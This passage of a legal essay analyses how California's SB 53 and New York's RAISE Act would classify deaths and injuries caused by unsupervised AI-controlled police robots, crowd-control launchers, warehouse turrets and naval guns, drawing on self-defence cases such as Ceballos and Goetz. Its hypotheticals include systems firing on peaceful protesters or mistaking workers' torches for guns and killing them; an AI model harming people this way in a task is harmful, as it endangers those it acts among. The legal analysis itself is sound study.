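One could still judge the killing by that officer's beliefs, and the deployer reading may lead to this. But under California's definition, an officer who expects that somebody might attack the courthouse at some point does not face an imminent threat, so the killing would be unlawful, even though an officer standing where the robot stood could clearly have fired lawfully. The deployer reading avoids this result if the department's general right to protect the cleaner is enough, but it then departs from the statutory rule, which is about officers and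 what they know.

It makes more sense to imagine an officer who had the robot's information and acted for the reasons shown in its records. This same-role reading suits police law because the standard is largely objective. If the records show that the robot detected the gun and fired because the man was about to shoot the cleaner, the officer would be justified. If the robot never detected the gun and fired because the man had crossed a painted line, the officer would not be justified, because section 835a counts only facts the officer knew at the time.

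Replacing the robot with a human also creates a problem that doesn't arise for soldiers. If a man shoots at a robot and nobody else is nearby, he threatens only property, but an officer in the robot's place would be in mortal danger and could shoot back. It would be strange if the clause therefore let a robot lawfully kill someone to prevent damage to itself. It is better to change only who fired, without assuming a threat to life that didn't exist. Similarly, section 835a makes allowance for officers who have to make quick judgments, but there is less reason to extend that allowance to a robot that can safely wait or retreat.

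A department might argue instead that the robot was carrying out an officer's orders. California's section 196 also protects "those acting by their command in their aid and assistance". "Those" presumably means people, but the crime-analog clause treats the robot's conduct as if a human had done it, so the robot's lack of legal personhood is not the main difficulty. It is harder to meet the requirement that the killing normally result from "a peace officer's use of force". If no officer knew about the man with the gun, it is hard to identify any officer's use of force that the imagined human helper could rely on.

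New York law gives helpers more latitude. Someone whom an officer has directed to help make an arrest may use deadly force if the officer directs or authorizes it, unless the helper knows that the officer has no right to do so. The helper may also use deadly force if they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend someone. But the first rule would rarely help justify a killing by an unsupervised robot. An officer who tells a robot to shoot a particular man if he raises his rifle is probably supervising it, in which case the clause does not apply. An order given hours earlier to "protect the building" leaves the robot unsupervised, but only weakly supports the claim that an officer authorized this killing.

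### Federal officers and *In re Neagle*

The federal exclusion does not cover state and local police. If a city's police and a federal agency used the same AI system at the same protest, the developer could disregard the agency's lawful use but not the city's.

Even without the exclusion, federal authority can prevent a killing from being a crime under state law. In 1889, Deputy Marshal David Neagle was in California protecting Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field from David Terry, who had threatened Field over a court case. According to the U.S. Marshals Service, Terry came up behind Field at breakfast and slapped him twice. Neagle shouted that he was an officer, Terry reached inside his coat, and Neagle shot him dead. Terry turned out to be unarmed. The local sheriff arrested both Neagle and Field for murder.

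A federal court ordered Neagle's release, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *In re Neagle* (1890). The Court held that if Neagle had done what federal law authorized, and no more than was "necessary and proper", he "cannot be guilty of a crime" under California law. Lawyers usually describe this rule as an immunity, but the Court's reasoning is closer to a justification. The decision therefore supports the view that a federal officer's authorized killing is not "murder" under SB 53, whether or not the federal exclusion applies.

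The rule does not protect everything federal officers do. Silverman explained in *Top DHS Lawyer Slams States Prosecuting ICE Agents* that courts consider whether federal law authorized the act and whether the act was necessary and proper, or the officer reasonably believed it was. In Minnesota, Hennepin County prosecutors have charged two Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers with assault. They accuse Gregory Morgan of pointing his gun at two people in another car in February 2026. Morgan says he did so because he feared for his safety. They accuse Christian Castro of firing through the front door of a home in January and hitting a man in the leg.

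Morgan moved his case to federal court. Blume (2026), in *ICE agent’s legal fate now rests with judge after emotional testimony*, reported in October that Judge Nancy Brasel would decide whether it should stay there. If it does, his lawyers plan to seek dismissal based on federal immunity. A federal court would still apply Minnesota's assault law, so moving the case does not by itself make his conduct lawful. James Percival, the chief lawyer of the Department of Homeland Security, has called such prosecutions "unconstitutional to the point of being frivolous". That claim is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on what each officer did.

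If a federal agency used an AI system in the same way, the system's developer would face the same dispute over whether the conduct was lawful, and might also struggle to find out what happened. Minnesota prosecutors investigating the fatal shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti had only just obtained important evidence in July 2026, after a long delay, according to ABC News' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in protest shooting deaths* (2026). A developer would have to decide within days whether to report an incident.

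### Sixty people injured at a protest

Police are unlikely to kill more than 50 people in one incident. When Philadelphia police dropped a bomb on a house in 1985, the bomb and the fire it started killed 11 people. But SB 53 and RAISE also count serious injuries, and police sometimes fire less-lethal weapons at large crowds.

Suppose a California city buys a system, built on a frontier model, to control rubber-bullet launchers around a public square. During a protest, with no officer supervising, the system fires for ten minutes and seriously injures 60 people. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", but the California Legislature's *AB48*, an earlier law on police force, offers a sensible guide. Its definition of "serious bodily injury" includes unconsciousness, lasting disfigurement and the prolonged loss of use of an organ. Under that definition, losing an eye would be a serious injury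 but a bruise would not.

Section 13652 of the California Penal Code limits when police may fire rubber bullets or tear gas at a crowd. Only trained peace officers may do so, and only to protect someone from death or serious injury or to control a dangerous and unlawful situation. Where reasonable, they must first try other methods, give repeated warnings and allow people time to leave. They must target people who are being violent and may not aim at the head or neck. Breaking a curfew or disobeying an order is not enough to justify firing. Only a commanding officer at the scene may authorize tear gas.

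Breaking these rules makes the force harder to justify, though it is not in itself assault. Prosecutors sometimes charge police with assault for their actions at protests. In 2022 a Texas grand jury indicted 19 Austin officers over force used at demonstrations in 2020, although prosecutors later dropped most of the cases.

The number of injuries may also change which standard applies. Section 835a defines deadly force as force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury, even if the weapon is supposed to be less lethal. If the system hit 100 people and seriously injured 60, the risk was plainly substantial, and the city would have to meet the stricter rule for deadly force. If it hit 2,000 and seriously injured 60, the city would have a better argument that each shot was not deadly force, but would find it much harder to justify firing at 2,000 people.

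| What the system did | Ordinary-person reading | Same-role reading | Deployer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fired at peaceful protesters who had broken a curfew | Assault | Assault | Assault |
| After warnings, it hit only people about to throw petrol bombs at others | Probably not assault, because a private person may defend others | Probably not assault | Uncertain, because only trained officers may fire |
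| It fired at the whole crowd because some people had petrol bombs | Assault | Probably assault | Probably assault |

In the second row, the deployer reading may be the least favourable to the developer, which reverses the usual pattern. A trained officer could lawfully have fired the same shots, but the city arguably had no right to let a machine fire them. The city would have only a weak argument that an officer "deployed" the rubber bullets by switching the system on, because the officer would have had no chance to identify who was violent or decide whether each shot was proportionate.

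The case is harder if 59 of the injured were about to throw petrol bombs and the 60th was a journalist whom the system deliberately shot for ignoring an order to leave. The statutes, read literally, could cover this because they count all the serious injuries in an incident that involves an assault. One could reply that only injuries from unlawful shots should count, or one such shot would make a largely lawful police operation count as a catastrophe. That reading seems closer to the laws' purpose, but a developer could not be confident that a court would agree.

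New York might treat injured bystanders differently from California, because carelessness is sometimes enough for assault in New York. The system might aim at violent protesters but carelessly hit people behind them, and an officer who did that could be guilty of assault in New York. Under section 35.30, an officer's right to use deadly force to arrest a dangerous felon also does not excuse recklessness toward innocent people. In California, deliberately firing into a packed crowd would probably be enough for assault, but a ricochet that nobody had reason to expect would not.

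If ICE had used the system instead, the developer would first have to consider whether the force was lawful federal activity. The ACLU of Minnesota accused federal agents of using chemical munitions and pepper spray widely against protesters and observers, but a judge dismissed its lawsuit in September 2026 (O'Neal, 2026, *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*). A court can dismiss a suit without deciding that the force was lawful, so the dismissal alone would not prove that the exclusion applied.

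## The Ceballos trap gun of 1974: self-defence carried out by a machine

In March 1970 someone stole tools from the home of Don Ceballos in San Anselmo, California. Two months later he found pry marks on his garage doors, so he mounted a loaded pistol inside, aimed it at the middle of the doors and ran a wire from it to one of them. Two days later, while he was out, two boys aged 15 and 16 came to the house. Neither had a gun or a knife. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door open, and the pistol fired, hitting him in the face.

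A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. He appealed, arguing that he could lawfully have shot a burglar himself and could therefore set a trap gun to do it. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction.

### The rule about deadly devices

In 1820 an English court held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after triggering one. The decision caused such protest that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns with intent to cause serious injury, except inside a house at night. American courts generally held people liable for what their devices did, but many made an exception if the owner, "were he present", could lawfully have used the same force against the intruder.

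The crime-analog clause and the older trap-gun rule both put a person in the machine's place and judge the act as if that person had done it. The older rule specified the person using the device, whereas SB 53 and RAISE refer only to "a human". The California Supreme Court explained that "were he present" was an indirect way of saying that people may do through a device whatever they may do directly, which is close to the deployer reading.

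The exception was also stricter about mistakes than ordinary self-defence. A person at the scene may act on a reasonable belief that an intruder is dangerous, but a device's owner had to show that the intruder really was. If a trap gun shot a boy carrying a realistic toy pistol, the owner could not argue that anyone would have thought it was real, because an owner who was there might have noticed that it was a toy.

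The court refused to adopt the exception in criminal cases because liability would depend on luck. Ceballos's conduct was the same whether the next person to open the door was a murderer or a firefighter. The court added that he would have lost even under the exception, because nobody was home and so the boys endangered no one.

This objection is weaker against the crime-analog clause, which does not decide whether anyone goes to prison. The legislatures in effect adopted for AI models a comparison like the one the court had rejected for trap guns. A judge who relied on *Ceballos* to call every defensive killing by an unsupervised system "murder" would be ignoring the clause's comparison to a human. On the deployer reading, though, the case is a serious problem for developers, because a private owner in California apparently has no right to leave a deadly device on guard.

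### Mercy and discretion

The court distrusted these devices because they endanger children, firefighters and police officers, and because they give no warning. It reasoned that a person at the scene might realize that deadly force is unnecessary, but the devices are "without mercy or discretion".

Ceballos's pistol responded only to the movement of a door. A system built on a frontier model could check who had opened it, call out a warning and wait for an answer. If it could reliably tell a firefighter from a gunman, most of the court's first concern would disappear. The outcome would also depend less on luck, because the owner could know in advance what kind of person the system would shoot, even without knowing who would come.

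Mercy is harder to replace. Stephen testified that he had not definitely decided to steal anything, and a homeowner who caught him might have shouted and let him run. Designers could program a system to do the same. But people also sometimes choose not to shoot someone they could lawfully shoot, and nothing in a system designed only to stay within the law would make it hold fire in such a case.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that robots would struggle to judge people, for example to tell whether someone was wounded or surrendering. AI models have since become far better at interpreting images and speech, so a developer would need recent tests of its own system rather than Heyns's doubts or the court's.

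### What a machine can defend

*Section 197* (2023) of the California Penal Code allows anyone to kill to resist an attempt to murder or seriously injure another person. The section also mentions resisting "a felony", but the court in *Ceballos* limited this to violent crimes that threaten death or serious injury, pointing out that otherwise a store detective could kill a shoplifter. The killer must reasonably believe that the threat is imminent and that killing is necessary to stop it. The section therefore doesn't allow killing someone because they may attack next week, or killing an attacker whom a locked door would stop.

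*N.Y. Penal Law Section 35.15* sets a similar rule. A person may use deadly force against someone they reasonably believe is using or about to use deadly force, or is committing certain crimes such as kidnapping or robbery. Unlike California, New York bars a person from using deadly force if they know they can avoid it by retreating with complete safety to themselves and others. This duty to retreat does not apply to people in their own homes who did not start the fight, or to police officers making an arrest.

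The prosecution has to disprove self-defence, which can mean proving that the defendant could have retreated safely. In July 2026 a New York appeal court reversed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had fired from a car after attackers shot at it. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2026), prosecutors had not proved that he could have retreated in complete safety or that he knew he could.

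Suppose a company uses a frontier model to control gun turrets around a warehouse. One night, with nobody supervising, 60 people break in and the turrets kill them all. If all 60 were armed and about to kill the night shift, and only lethal force would have stopped them, a human who shot them would have been defending others, so the killings would not be murder on the ordinary-person or same-role reading. New York's duty to retreat would make little difference, because the workers would still be in danger if their defender left. The deployer reading is less favourable in California because of *Ceballos*.

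If the warehouse was empty and the 60 were looters, the killings would be murder on all three readings. The New York Penal Law's *Article 35* (2013) has separate sections on defending people, defending premises and preventing theft, and the section on theft does not allow deadly force. New York allows deadly force when it is necessary to prevent arson, so the killings might not be murder there if the looters were about to burn the building.

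The looters might instead attack the turrets. A turret is not alive, so defending it is defending property. As with the police robot that a gunman shoots at, imagining a human in the machine's place should not turn the attack into a threat to life. But if destroying the turrets would expose the workers to the attackers, defending the turrets would be a way of protecting people.

### Holding fire

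A machine can wait before firing because it risks only its own destruction. Heyns, borrowing a phrase from the writer Peter Singer, wrote that robots "can shoot second". He described a soldier who meets a stranger and cannot tell whether the stranger is a fighter or a civilian. The soldier may shoot at once out of fear for their own life, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

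By this argument, if only some hardware would have been lost had the turrets waited, an early shot was not necessary to save anyone. A developer could not justify the shot by arguing that a frightened guard in the same position would have fired.

One reply is that a machine can safely wait for an attacker to shoot first only when the machine is the target. If a gunman is aiming at a worker, a turret that shoots second shoots after the worker has been hit. The ability to wait is therefore less useful for defending people than for defending the machine itself, where the right to kill is weakest.

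Heyns did not think patience was enough to make these weapons acceptable. He argued that a human should decide on each killing and bear responsibility for it, and that machines, which lack "morality and mortality", should not have power over life and death. He called for national moratoria, and Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* reported that he warned the Human Rights Council of "mechanical slaughter". His argument supports banning or restricting such weapons, but it does not make a killing "murder" under SB 53 or RAISE if a human could lawfully have done the same.

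Heyns also warned against judging robots by the minimum standards that the law sets for humans, because people sometimes exceed those standards and robots might not. The crime-analog clause applies roughly those minimum standards to models. A system that killed whenever the law allowed a human to kill might kill far more people than human guards would, without any of the killings being murder.

### Honest but unreasonable belief

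Suppose the system mistakes the torches of 60 workers for guns during a night-time fire drill, classifies the workers as attackers about to storm the security office, and kills them. A careful guard would have recognized the torches.

In California, a human who made this mistake honestly would be guilty of voluntary manslaughter rather than murder, under a doctrine called imperfect self-defence. The California Supreme Court explained in *People v. Elmore* (2014) that a person who really believes they must kill in self-defence believes they are acting lawfully, so they lack express malice. The court has extended this rule to implied malice. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 571. Voluntary Manslaughter* (2025), a standard jury instruction, also covers imperfect defence of another person, which matters for a machine because it has no life of its own to defend. The California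 Supreme Court held in *People v. Schuller* (2023) that where there is substantial evidence of such a belief, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

A machine may not be able to have an "honest belief". Section 198, in the California Penal Code's *Chapter 1. Homicide* (2010), also requires some people who kill in defence to have acted from fear alone, and a turret does not feel fear. But as with police robots, one can assume that the imagined human reached the same conclusions that the system acted on, according to its records.

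Juvenile cases offer a partial precedent. In *In re Christian S.*, the trial court had to decide what crime a killing by a boy would have been "if committed by an adult". The California Supreme Court later considered whether the boy's own belief that he was in danger could rule out malice, so the hypothetical changed his age but kept his actual belief.

*Elmore* also set a limit that could matter for AI. Charles Elmore, who had schizophrenia, stabbed a stranger at a bus stop with a sharpened paintbrush handle. The court held that imperfect self-defence requires a misreading of something real. A person who mistakes a stick for a snake meets that requirement, but one who sees a snake where there is nothing snakelike is deluded and can plead only insanity. A system that mistakes torches for guns has likewise misread something real, while one that registers guns in empty hands is closer to being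 deluded. Insanity has no clear counterpart for software, so the latter error is more likely to count as murder, although a court might hesitate if the crowd was real and behaving strangely.

The court also noted that this way of ruling out malice does not extend to mistakes of fact in general. That weakens the argument that a soldier who carelessly mistook wedding guests for enemy troops would be guilty only of manslaughter in California. The argument would be stronger if the soldier had also believed that the guests were about to attack.

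New York has no equivalent doctrine. In 1984 Bernhard Goetz shot four young men on a subway train after one or two of them approached him and asked for five dollars. In *People v. Goetz* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals reinstated charges of attempted murder and assault that lower courts had dismissed. It held that a defendant's belief must be objectively reasonable, though the jury can take the defendant's circumstances into account. The court traced this standard to an 1849 decision about what "any reasonable man" would believe. A jury later acquitted him of everything except a gun charge.

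In New York, an unreasonable belief that deadly force is necessary does not justify using it, and an intentional killing is normally murder. A defendant can reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance, but it would be hard to attribute that state to a gun turret.

### Whether assault fills the gap

The deaths of the 60 workers probably fall within SB 53, even though its crime-analog clause omits manslaughter, because the shooting would also be an assault. Assault in California does not require malice, so the shooting would still be an assault if it rested on an honest belief that did not justify it.

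The California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Iraheta* (2014) supports this conclusion. Carlos Iraheta had fired into a car and killed the driver, and said he had seen the driver holding a pistol. The jury could not agree on murder but convicted him of shooting at an occupied vehicle. The appeal court held that imperfect self-defence did not apply to that offence, because the offence does not require malice aforethought, the special kind of malice needed for murder. Ordinary assault requires no malice at all. The Supreme Court once applied imperfect self-defence to an assault by a prisoner, but that offence expressly required malice aforethought.

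| Why the system fired | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The people were about to kill someone | No crime | No crime |
| It made a mistake that a reasonable person could have made | No crime | No crime |
| It carelessly mistook torches for guns | Voluntary manslaughter and assault | Murder |
| It registered guns in empty hands | Probably murder | Murder |

The table applies to the ordinary-person and same-role readings, and assumes that a safe retreat was impossible in New York.

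A developer could object, with some force, that nearly every shooting is an assault, so this interpretation makes the omission of manslaughter pointless. But the omission still matters when carelessness alone causes deaths, for example when a system wrongly treats a building as empty. Such deaths would usually not be assaults in California. And both statutes count deaths as well as injuries, whichever of the listed crimes the model's conduct resembles, so the clause's ordinary wording covers an assault that kills 60 people.

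### Automatic defences of ships and bases

Besides the Phalanx gun on ships, Heyns listed the American C-RAM system, which can automatically destroy incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Shooting down a shell kills nobody, and neither system was built on a frontier model. But a defensive weapon can kill more than 50 people if its target is carrying passengers. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board, although in that case the captain had approved the launch.

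Suppose a foreign navy uses a frontier model to control a ship's guns, and the guns kill 60 people approaching in small boats. The navy might call this self-defence, but it could defend the killings on three different legal grounds.

A sailor's personal self-defence is the same right everyone has, so it applies in peacetime and even on the ordinary-person reading. If the boats were full of explosives and about to ram a ship with 200 people aboard, a private person who fired on them would have been defending others. The threat must be imminent, and nobody may shoot at a boat merely because it has come too close.

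Unit self-defence is a commander's authority to protect the ship or base as a whole. American rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire, let commanders respond to a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one. This may allow them to fire earlier than a sailor could in personal self-defence. But these orders create no exception to the law of murder, so the commander would still need a justification such as public authority. An ordinary person has no such authority, so unit self-defence helps only on the same-role and deployer readings.

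If the 60 were enemy sailors in a war between states, the navy could lawfully attack them whether or not they threatened anyone, so it would not need to rely on self-defence. If they were fishermen, only self-defence or a reasonable mistake could justify killing them.

Heyns thought that a weapon set only to return fire might comply with the law of war on a traditional battlefield. The same weapon would be much riskier in a busy harbour in peacetime. If one of ten boats fired and the guns destroyed all ten, the people on the other nine might have threatened nobody.

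If a sailor were at a console, the whole incident might fall outside the crime-analog clause, but meaningful supervision would be difficult. Heyns observed that robots can decide in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor may be unable to examine. A ship's crew under missile attack may have even less time than the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

Defence of others, the simplest justification for letting a ship's guns fire, also becomes harder to use if the navy has removed the crew to keep them safe. In peacetime, attackers who blow up an unmanned ship may destroy a great deal of property without endangering anyone's life, and neither California nor New York generally allows a person to kill solely to protect property.
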